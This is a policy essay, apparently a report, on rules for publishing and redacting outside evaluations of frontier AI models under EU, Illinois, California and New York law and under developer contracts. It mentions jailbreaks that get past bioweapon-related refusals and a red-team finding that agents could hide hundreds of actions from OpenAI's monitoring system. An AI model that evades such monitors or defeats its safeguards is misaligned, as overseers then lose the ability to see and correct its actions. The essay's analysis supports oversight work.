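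A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and confirms this in the report. The third party then provides an attestation, a statement about the information it has seen. Readers can't see the details, but they don't have to rely entirely on the developer's description.

STREAM also asks for at least one sample question and answer from each test. Developers may remove large parts of a dangerous example if readers can still see how difficult the task is. McCaslin and colleagues include an invented example that shows the kind of task a model faced without revealing how to do it. Markers replace the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps and give the approximate length of the missing passages. A note places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

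Most of the 28 criteria concern information that would not help anyone make a weapon, such as how many questions the developer asked and how it chose the human comparison group. A developer that withheld these details would have trouble justifying it on safety grounds. The standard therefore makes it easier to notice when a developer cites safety without good reason.

But the developer still decides what is sensitive, because McCaslin and colleagues don't expect it to publish anything it believes would create a meaningful security risk or reveal its proprietary methods. The third party attests to the missing information but doesn't overrule the developer. A stronger version of this arrangement would let the third party state publicly that a passage should have stayed in.

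### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is one government body that could do this job. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

In early 2024 the institute said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from using them to manipulate its tests. It planned to publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. That May it published results for five models, which it identified only by colour.

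Replacing a model's name with a colour mostly protects its developer. A dangerous laboratory method is just as dangerous when readers don't know which model produced it. Hiding the name has some public benefit, since a named result could show a criminal which model to try, but the institute could get the same benefit by withholding the name only until the developer had fixed the safeguards.

The explanation also put trade secrets and hazards in the same list. A reader who notices something is missing can't tell whether the institute left it out to protect a company or the public. The institute could separate the two and publish its test for each without revealing the missing material.

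### An example of a layered report

ISED recommends giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. Suppose an assessor tests whether an unreleased model could help with laboratory problems that would normally hold back someone making a biological weapon. The assessor has 200 unpublished questions, on which specialists average 45%, and records before the test that a score below 40% would be strong evidence that the model lacks this ability.

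The model scores 62% with its safeguards off. Its true score is probably between 55% and 69%, allowing for chance in the choice of questions. With the safeguards on, it refuses almost every question until the assessor finds a jailbreak that makes it answer most of them.

| Reader | What the assessor provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The scores, the specialists' average, the 40% threshold, the severity of the finding and the assessor's confidence in it, and a redaction statement | On a date fixed before the test |
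| Vetted researchers | How experts wrote and checked the questions, how the assessor prompted the model and marked its answers, and sample questions with the dangerous parts removed | The same date |
| A public authority | The full questions, the model's answers and the jailbreak | As soon as the test ends |
| The developer | The jailbreak, and a draft of the public report to check for errors | The jailbreak at once, and the draft a week before publication |

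The assessor rates the severity as high, because the model outperformed specialists on problems that matter for making a weapon. It rates its confidence as moderate, because good written advice may not be enough for someone to succeed in a laboratory. Because the ratings are separate, a reader can accept that the possible harm is serious and still doubt that the test proves much about real attacks.

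The vetted researchers can check whether that doubt is justified without seeing the correct answers. They might find, for instance, that many questions concern techniques a weapon maker wouldn't need, and argue that the severity is too high. The public authority can check that the full questions match their description and that the redaction statement is accurate.

The jailbreak needs a separate publication timetable. If the developer releases the model before repairing its safeguards, announcing that the safeguards can fail may encourage people to look for the weakness. The assessor could withhold that part of the finding for 30 days, then publish it in general terms even if the repair is unfinished. The assessor could keep the method secret for longer if it would still work on other companies' models.

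A system like this would be easier to run than the one the US government tried to create for the bird flu papers. The flu details could help detect an outbreak only if they reached scientists and health officials around the world, but one authority can check an AI test. A channel for sharing test details already exists. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share many details of their tests with national AI institutes and other selected organisations.

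### Whether developers could use "hazard" as a pretext

A developer could describe almost any unwelcome finding about biology or hacking as hazardous. Outsiders would struggle to dispute the claim because they couldn't see the evidence. Even experts who can see it may disagree. After hundreds of hours of work, a third of the voting members of NSABB, the bird flu board, thought Fouchier's paper was too dangerous to publish, and the rest did not. The board's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) later described such assessments as "informed but subjective judgments".

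A narrow test helps. The same draft report lists four features that could justify restricting a paper on H5N1:

- The research creates a virus that could cause substantial harm.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the information with little extra knowledge and readily available skills and materials.

The board did not treat these four features as a checklist, and a study might justify restrictions without having all of them. The last feature is the most useful for AI tests because it separates a finding from the instructions behind it. A score of 62% might be alarming, but nobody can make a weapon with it, whereas a working jailbreak for a model already on sale takes almost no skill to use. A developer that wanted to withhold the score as hazardous would have to explain how the number itself would help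 an attacker.

The assessor and the public authority can also agree on the categories before the test. If they decide that the score will be published whatever it is, the developer can't later claim that a bad score is too hazardous to publish. The bird flu board similarly wanted researchers to identify risks early rather than when a manuscript was ready for publication. The agreement still needs an exception for unexpected hazards, but the developer should have to justify using it.

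Developers' past reports are another check. If a company publishes precise biological test scores when its models do badly, but withholds the same kind of score when a model does well, it is probably protecting itself. The questions and answers may be dangerous in both cases, but how the company reports an average score should not depend on whether it is reassuring.

When the developer and the assessor still disagree, a neutral referee should decide and give written reasons. The bird flu board showed that such reasons can be published without revealing the hazardous details. Its published findings explain both the majority's and the minority's views, including their disagreement about how lethal and transmissible the altered viruses were. A developer that had to make a similar argument in writing couldn't simply cite "safety", and outsiders could compare its arguments across reports.

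Neutrality can be hard to establish, though. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports that Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, accused NIH officials of planning the March meeting so that the board would reverse its advice. Osterholm directs the research centre that publishes CIDRAP News. He wrote that some of the experts who spoke at the meeting did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka and would be affected by the outcome. He also called the security briefing incomplete. NIH denied designing the agenda to produce a particular result, and pointed out that the papers had been revised since the board first saw them.

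NIH was in an awkward position because it had funded the research and also organised its review, though Osterholm's letter doesn't prove that the meeting was rigged. Ehrlich, who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, proposed a separate commission with its own staff, budget and agenda. Under this proposal, the agency that had paid for the research could take only a limited part in discussing it. A referee for AI tests would need similar protection from developers, so it shouldn't depend on them for money or for permission to see the next model.

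A government referee may have interests of its own. Intelligence agencies could want to use a hacking technique a model has discovered, and would then prefer that the flaw go unrepaired. An office separate from those agencies and required to follow the fixed repair periods would be less likely to keep a finding secret for that reason.

The referee also needs a deadline, because a dispute as long as the one over the bird flu papers could outlast the model being tested. If the referee hasn't ruled by the publication date, the assessor should publish the finding without the disputed details. If the referee withholds a whole report because the finding itself is dangerous, it should announce the decision and set a date to reconsider it.

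## Laws that require outside assessment of AI developers

No law yet provides for a neutral referee for hazardous results, which would need legal backing. Several laws make AI developers accept some outside scrutiny, or prepare for it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission test models itself. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California will vet and register auditors but won't require anyone to use them. New York's legislature dropped an audit requirement before it finished its law.

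The EU also has a Code of Practice, a set of commitments developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. It comes closer than any of these statutes to letting outsiders publish what they find.

| | Who gets in | Who chooses them | Who receives the findings | Who publishes or redacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Commission officials and independent experts | Commission | Commission | Nobody has to publish |
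| Code, before release | Outside evaluators | Developer | Developer, and the Commission through the developer's report | Depends on the contract |
| Code, after release | Outside evaluators | Developer, using published criteria | Evaluator and developer | Evaluator, usually within 30 business days |
| Illinois | Auditor | Developer | Developer, with a redacted copy for the state | Developer |
| California | Auditor, if the developer wants one | Developer | Developer | Depends on the contract |
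| New York | Nobody | – | – | Developer, for its own documents |

### The European Commission's power to test models

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, evaluate a model when the documents supplied are not enough to show whether the developer complies. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

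The Commission may ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, though "appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover them. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can appoint experts to do the testing, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of every AI provider. The developer has no say in who is appointed, but the experts answer the Commission's questions and report to it. Article 92 doesn't require anyone to publish the results, and it leaves the detailed arrangements for experts to secondary legislation.

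Article 78 imposes confidentiality on everyone involved in applying the Act. It protects trade secrets, confidential business information, source code, investigations and national security. The trade secret protection has an exception, taken from a 2016 EU directive, for people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. An expert who discovered that a developer had lied about its safeguards could rely on that exception, but only as a defence after disclosing the lie. The exception wouldn't cover information that is confidential for another reason, such as a continuing investigation.

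Article 78 does not list a developer's reputation among the interests it protects. The Commission could therefore probably publish a conclusion about a model's dangers if it left out the technical secrets behind that conclusion. As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation under Article 92, so nobody knows how much it would publish.

### What the Code of Practice adds

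The EU AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, try to make it misbehave and document the results. The Act's preamble mentions outside testing as one way to do this, but the binding articles don't require providers to let outsiders in. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does require it of companies that sign. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying with the Act.

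Signatories to the Code commit to having qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks before release. A signatory can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. Evaluators should get adequate time and access, including access to versions with few safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests, twice what METR had for Claude Opus 5.5.

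The Code is weaker on what these evaluators may publish. Signatories must include any available outside reports in the model report they send to the AI Office and leave evaluators in control of publishing their findings, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A contract like OpenAI's, which required approval before publication, fits badly with that control, but the Code doesn't clearly forbid it at this stage.

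The rules for models already on the market are stronger. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, to its chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories still choose the evaluators, but they must publish their selection criteria and must not train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

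Signatories promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators may not:

- deliberately disrupt the service
- misuse confidential user data
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- use findings as a threat
- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

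That procedure must bar the company from delaying or blocking publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. The rule is much like coordinated disclosure in computer security, with a fixed embargo and an exception for hazards. Its main weakness is that the developer is the first to judge whether the exception applies. The promise also seems to protect only evaluators whom the developer has admitted, not researchers who probe the model through an ordinary account.

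Signatories publish a summary of each model report if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The AI Office receives the report without those cuts, so an official can check the summary against it.

### The Illinois audits

Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

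From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, such a developer must hire a third-party auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act, but the Act limits the audit to one section. That section requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new model. The audit does not cover the duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

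The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The law doesn't mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that it can't verify a claimed test result without rerunning the test, but a developer could reply that a compliance audit needs only the records.

The developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises, restrict copying and note-taking, and impose confidentiality to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can redact the published report on almost the same grounds, but not to protect confidential business information. For example, a developer can forbid its auditor to discuss an embarrassing staffing shortage, but it can't remove the shortage from the report unless one of the other grounds applies.

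Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". Each redaction must be "necessary" for one of the listed purposes, and the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material. This right to redact is much narrower than the one Anthropic and OpenAI had in 2026, when they could redact any non-public information from some of METR's reports.

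But the developer applies the test first, and the state can't easily check its decisions. The developer sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and if either office asks for access to the report, that version is redacted too. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by these offices from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. But they did not require developers to hand them over.

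The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant document. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### When the developer's summary misleads

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for biological risks before release, and the auditor finds that staff skipped the test for two of five models. The developer writes in its summary that it substantially complied, "with some opportunities to improve documentation". It also blacks out the paragraph on the two models in the published copy of the report, citing public safety.

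Both steps are probably unlawful. Large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The redaction is also hard to defend, because revealing that a test didn't happen wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

An auditor would notice a misleading summary at once, but the Illinois law doesn't give it a right to speak. The law's confidentiality clause has no exception for correcting the summary or for warning the Attorney General. The rule against silencing whistleblowers covers only a developer's own employees who work on serious risks, so it doesn't protect an outside auditor. The law also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act so that no employer may retaliate against an employee who discloses a violation in good faith. That could stop an audit firm from firing a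 junior auditor for such a disclosure, but it wouldn't stop the developer from suing the firm for breach of contract.

The auditor might win, because courts sometimes refuse to enforce contracts that conceal lawbreaking. The auditor would still be safer negotiating an exception to the confidentiality terms before signing, which the law allows because it permits such terms but doesn't require them. But an auditor that insists on an exception may lose the contract to one that doesn't.

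An auditor can also leave technical detail out of its verdict and list of deviations, and put the sensitive evidence in an appendix. The developer then has no good reason to redact the verdict or the list, which readers need most.

### Auditors in California and New York

California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. The first (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The criteria must include whether the organisation is free from the developer's control "in reaching conclusions or making recommendations". The required criteria don't include control over publication.

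These organisations must report to the legislature every year on their own methods and funding, but not on what they found at any developer. They may redact those reports on grounds similar to those in Illinois. No developer has to hire such an organisation, and Senator McNerney's office, speaking for the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary.

A developer might still want an audit because it counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm caused by its model. Earlier text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gave developers a much stronger incentive. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption, which helps people who sue but gives developers less reason to seek an audit.

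The second law sets rules for the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with California law. They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. They must disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, which would make it harder for a developer to present a narrow audit as a thorough one.

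The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The law doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The public register will list auditors but not the audits they do, so readers won't be able to tell whether a report is missing.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, earlier versions also barred auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information without written permission, except in listed cases such as a subpoena or an official inquiry from a regulator. The final law dropped this clause, but a developer can still put the same ban in its contract, and auditors lost a statutory assurance that they could answer a regulator's questions. The final law does protect an audit firm's employees who report the firm to the Attorney General, but only if they are reporting the firm's own violations of the auditing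 rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Large developers must still publish a safety framework and describe the role of third parties in assessing each new model, but a developer that used no third parties can apparently just report that. Developers may redact sensitive details if they explain the redactions, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that a new state office can make further rules, though the office may be reluctant to restore an audit duty that the legislature had just removed.

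### Why an audit duty is not a right to do research

An auditor in Illinois must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. The developer has a lot of influence over the result because it writes the framework. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, such as how the company protects unreleased weights, but it leaves the thresholds and most of the methods to the developer. A company that promises little will therefore find it easier to pass than one that promises a lot. The auditor can report that a developer did everything it promised without considering whether the promises were adequate.

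The law is also about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in people who were already unwell would fall outside this definition even if it harmed thousands of them one at a time, and the auditor would have no duty to investigate. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a vetted researcher who suspected such harm could choose to study it and request ChatGPT data to do so. None of the laws on AI developers gives researchers a similar right to study the model.

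An Illinois auditor's work is harder to check than published research, which describes its method so that others can repeat it or find mistakes. The auditor may have had to leave its notes on site, and nobody else has a right to see the same records. If the auditor misreads them, the error could last until the next audit, when the developer may hire the same firm again.

One big advantage of audits over research is that they are mandatory. Few academics would spend months finding out whether a company had held the internal reviews it promised, and a journal probably wouldn't publish the findings. An annual audit covers such questions even in years when nobody suspects a problem, so a right to do research wouldn't replace it.

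### Would compulsory publication make developers share less?

Developers can object that forced publication would defeat its own purpose. An auditor relies on staff to mention things it doesn't know to ask about, and staff will say less if they expect their remarks to appear on the company website. Lawyers will sit in on interviews. Employees may stop writing down their doubts about a model, which would make the company less safe as well as harder to audit.

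This worry is reasonable for conversations but weaker for documents, since the Illinois law entitles the auditor to the records it needs. That right could be firmer, because the law penalises failing to have an audit but not obstructing one, whereas the EU can fine a developer for refusing access. Publication also covers only the report, not everything the auditor saw or heard, and the developer can still remove real secrets from it, though not unfavourable conclusions.

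None of the US audit rules has yet applied to anyone, so there is little evidence of how developers would behave under them. The best available comparison is Anthropic's voluntary agreement to host METR staff without holding a veto over their findings about risk. It shows that a developer can give outside researchers wide access and still let them publish freely, but one company's choice doesn't show how a reluctant developer would act under a legal duty.

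A better answer to the objection is to require two reports. The auditor would send the full report to a public authority in confidence and publish a version without the secrets. The Code of Practice already takes roughly this approach to developers' own model reports. Two reports wouldn't guarantee candour, because a developer might fear the authority, which can fine it, more than the public. The authority might also fail to act on an alarming report, so the public version should include the auditor's verdict and a statement that it matches the verdict in the full report.

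Illinois could adopt this with a small amendment requiring the auditor to send its unredacted report directly to the Attorney General, who could then read the redacted passages before deciding whether the developer had a good reason to redact them. The state already exempts such reports from freedom of information requests.

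## Proposed publication terms for access to closed models

No law yet lets outside assessors study a closed AI model and publish the findings in their own words. Most proposals for wider access focus on how outsiders would get it, while detailed rules on what assessors may publish come mostly from evaluators' own standards and from contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated in 2026.

### Early proposals for required access

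In 2023 NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, asked for public comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models recommended mandated access for researchers evaluating foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build other products on. In 2024 NTIA described the recommended access as "mediated by provider consent", perhaps in a sandbox, an isolated computer system.

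It is unclear how access can be both mandated and subject to consent. If the developer can refuse a particular researcher, the mandate does little more than require developers to accept applications. If the developer can only settle practical details, the proposal is close to Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a regulator makes the final decision. NTIA's summary doesn't resolve this, and one of its two footnotes on the recommendation even refers to consent from the model's deployer instead of its provider.

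In another comment, the Alignment Research Center, which then housed METR, cited the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's practice of keeping a team inside every major bank in the city. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it admitted METR's staff in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Bank supervision is a good model for access but a poor one for publication. Bank examiners report to the supervisor, and US rules keep their examination reports confidential, so an AI assessor working on the same terms would publish almost none of what they saw.

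NTIA concluded that AI companies need to vet researchers and control how they share sensitive information. It did not propose a rule on what researchers could publish.

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, looked at six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It found that developers acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that suited their priorities or threatened their business less. Seven of its eight recommendations are for industry, such as cheaper access and stable model versions that let others repeat an experiment. The eighth is for policymakers to create an access programme run by an independent mediator.

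Harrington and Vermeulen used Article 40 as a comparison and noted that it could already cover AI products built into very large platforms. Two research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had used it to request data about Microsoft's Copilot. But none of the eight headings in Harrington and Vermeulen's list of recommendations deals with control over findings. An independent mediator would help indirectly, since a developer that doesn't choose its researchers can't reward lenient ones by inviting them back. But the mediator could still accept a broad NDA, as a Digital Services Coordinator can.

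The EU has since come closest to adopting these ideas. Article 40 covers ChatGPT data, and the EU's Code of Practice includes outside evaluations. No country appears to have adopted Stanford's mandate or Mozilla's independent mediator for the models themselves.

### What later standards and frameworks say about findings

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI models, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Such a standard binds the evaluators who adopt it, but it affects a developer only if an evaluator gets the same terms into a contract.

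SecureBio, whose practices build on AEF-1, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The standard would have more force if every evaluator with the necessary skills refused to work on worse terms. A developer that has promised the public an independent evaluation would then have to accept the standard's terms or break its promise.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, describes its members' practices in *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Outsiders may help to assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. The report's summary lists three possible benefits: confirming safety claims, adding "methodological independence" and supplementing the developer's expertise. A developer could get the last two from a report it keeps internal, and much of the first if it only wants to convince its own managers. Someone could therefore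 accept the developers' case for outside assessment and still oppose a right to publish.

Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't make developers trustworthy, because many details about safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose deep access for auditors, graded on four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The level indicates how far to trust the auditor's conclusion, not how much of the evidence readers can see. A one-page summary of an AAL-4 audit might deserve more trust than a full report of an AAL-1 audit, even though readers could check much less of it. For publication, they rely on a public tracker and arbitration over redactions.

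Two other papers from 2026 focus on giving assessors access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues do not list freedom to publish among an evaluator's needs. Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, address how to give outsiders access securely. An assessor who can't copy a training recipe is less likely to publish part of it by accident. But assessors also remember what they read, so a developer would still want to check a draft for secrets.

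*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that each evaluation come with a standard summary of its context, covering who the auditors were, what they examined, how they worked, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results. A card could show that the developer had approved the text, so readers could discount the findings accordingly. It wouldn't help if the developer blocked the report, because the card is published only with the report.

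These frameworks mostly assume that a trusted assessor can examine secret evidence and report a verdict on the public's behalf. Cotra, one of the METR investigators of the Hugging Face attack, doubts that this works yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. She argues in her own name that safety standards can't develop if they rest on "opaque judgment".

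There is good reason to treat AI assessments differently from company accounts. An accountant's one-paragraph opinion is useful because accountants broadly agree on how to check a balance sheet. If two AI assessors look at the same evidence and disagree about how dangerous a model is, readers can't tell from the verdicts alone who is right, and other researchers can't improve on methods they haven't seen.

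### Protection from lawsuits and account bans

Another group of proposals would protect researchers who test a model without asking the developer. NTIA describes the risk that companies will accuse such researchers of infringing copyright, breaking a contract or getting around technical controls. The US Supreme Court's interpretation of the federal computer fraud law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) may make some of this research legally safer, but NTIA says the decision has not fully dispelled researchers' fears.

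A company can also close a researcher's account. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few developers had an adequate process for appealing this, and that existing promises of protection might not stop legal risk from deterring researchers. Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). The developer would not sue researchers or suspend their accounts over good-faith safety research that followed its rules for disclosing vulnerabilities.

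These promises are valuable, but they don't give anyone a right to publish what they learned under an NDA. Suppose two researchers find that a model gives dangerous advice to people who seem to be having a mental health crisis. Anna found the problem using the public chatbot and never agreed to keep her results secret, so once the developer has promised not to sue her or close her account, she faces few obstacles to publishing. Ben found it in an unreleased version, after signing a contract that makes all his results confidential. The safe harbour protects only his testing, which the developer had already authorised, so the developer can still sue him for breaking the NDA if he publishes.

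A safe harbour would help Ben only if it overrode his contract, which legislation can do. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids any term in a standard-form contract that forbids customers to publish honest reviews, with an exception for trade secrets. A similar law for AI assessments could make confidentiality terms unenforceable against safety findings. It would also have to cover negotiated contracts, because the agreements that give assessors the deepest access are unlikely to be standard forms.

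Ben also has more to lose than Anna, because he can't study unreleased models at all if the developer ends his access. If Anna is banned, she may be able to continue with another account or a colleague's.

### The promises to host evaluators

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that it would also work with the consulting firm Accenture, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. The promises settled little about publication. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see "or how they should report what they find."

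Anthropic set some publication terms in October, when it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promises that METR "will publish the results of its risk assessments." According to Infobae, Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR's staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

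Anthropic also said that evaluators need four things, which Infobae lists as expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish their observations. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier lack the freedom to publish. A first project isn't an obvious place to require approval for publication, because that is when readers know least about the evaluator and the developer. Anthropic could reply that these evaluators are doing narrow pilot projects and may earn more freedom later.

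In mid-October, OpenAI had not yet presented a plan of its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But over the summer it had already let METR and Redwood Research try to defeat its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full 61 pages of their findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

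A broad summary is defensible while a monitoring system has flaws that agents could exploit. One of the flaws would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this. Once the patches are in place, security is a weaker reason for keeping the other pages private, and it was never a good reason to stop the researchers from disclosing that there were redactions. METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future work, and the terms Apollo Research announced for its work inside OpenAI in November are better.

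| Work | What the developer may do to the public text | What the assessor may say about removals |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring, July–August 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing independently |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Redact narrow categories set in advance | Whether the removals were justified |
| METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
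| Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI, from November | Request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions |

A developer that gives up its veto can still withhold important evidence if it keeps a broad right to redact. Anthropic had no veto over METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic nonetheless removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some removals were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information. By contrast, Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions to their October review, which it could have vetoed, and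 that they changed none of their conclusions.

The November report does not test the terms for METR's embedded team. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work began well before the September promise and was separate from it. METR's list of updates up to 5 November has no report from the embedded team, so nobody outside the two organisations knows how much the "narrow" categories cover in practice.

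### A model clause

A law on access could settle these questions in advance, so that assessors wouldn't have to negotiate them with each developer. Such a law, or a voluntary contract, could use the following illustrative clause.

1. The assessor decides whether and when to publish its findings, and in what words. It does not need the developer's consent.
2. The assessor sends the developer a draft ten working days before publication. The developer may comment on accuracy, and the assessor may reject the comments. If the developer does not reply in time, the assessor may publish.
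3. The developer may require the removal only of (a) technical details that it has kept secret and that a competitor could use, (b) personal data, (c) details that would help someone defeat a safeguard or security system that the developer has not yet repaired, and (d) details that would materially help someone cause serious physical harm. A public authority may also require removals under (c) and (d).
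4. Nobody may remove a conclusion about whether a risk exists or how serious it is, unless the referee finds that the conclusion itself falls under (d).
5. Whoever wants a removal must identify the passage and give reasons in writing. If the assessor disagrees, a referee chosen before the work began, and independent of everyone involved, decides within five working days. Meanwhile the assessor may publish everything that is not in dispute.
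6. The report marks each removal, names the ground for it and states whether it affects the conclusions. The assessor may say that it disagrees. A removal under (c) ends after 30 days unless the referee extends it.
7. The assessor may give the full report to the public authority at any time.
8. The developer may not sue the assessor, suspend its accounts or cut short its access because of its findings or because it published them under this clause.

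The review and any dispute take at most 15 working days, half the longest delay that the EU's Code of Practice normally allows. Ten days should be enough for the developer's review, since OpenAI reviewed two of METR's reports in less than a week each. If a company plans to release a dangerous model before this process ends, the assessor can warn the authority immediately under item 7.

Item 8 can't stop a developer from declining to renew a contract. Under a mandate, the law could require the authority to choose the assessors, so the developer would have no contract to withhold.

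### The trade-secret objection

McCandlish defended the removals from METR's November report with an argument that any model publication clause has to address. He accepted that the removals made the work harder to check. But he thought revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially damaging and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." That would increase the danger METR was worried about.

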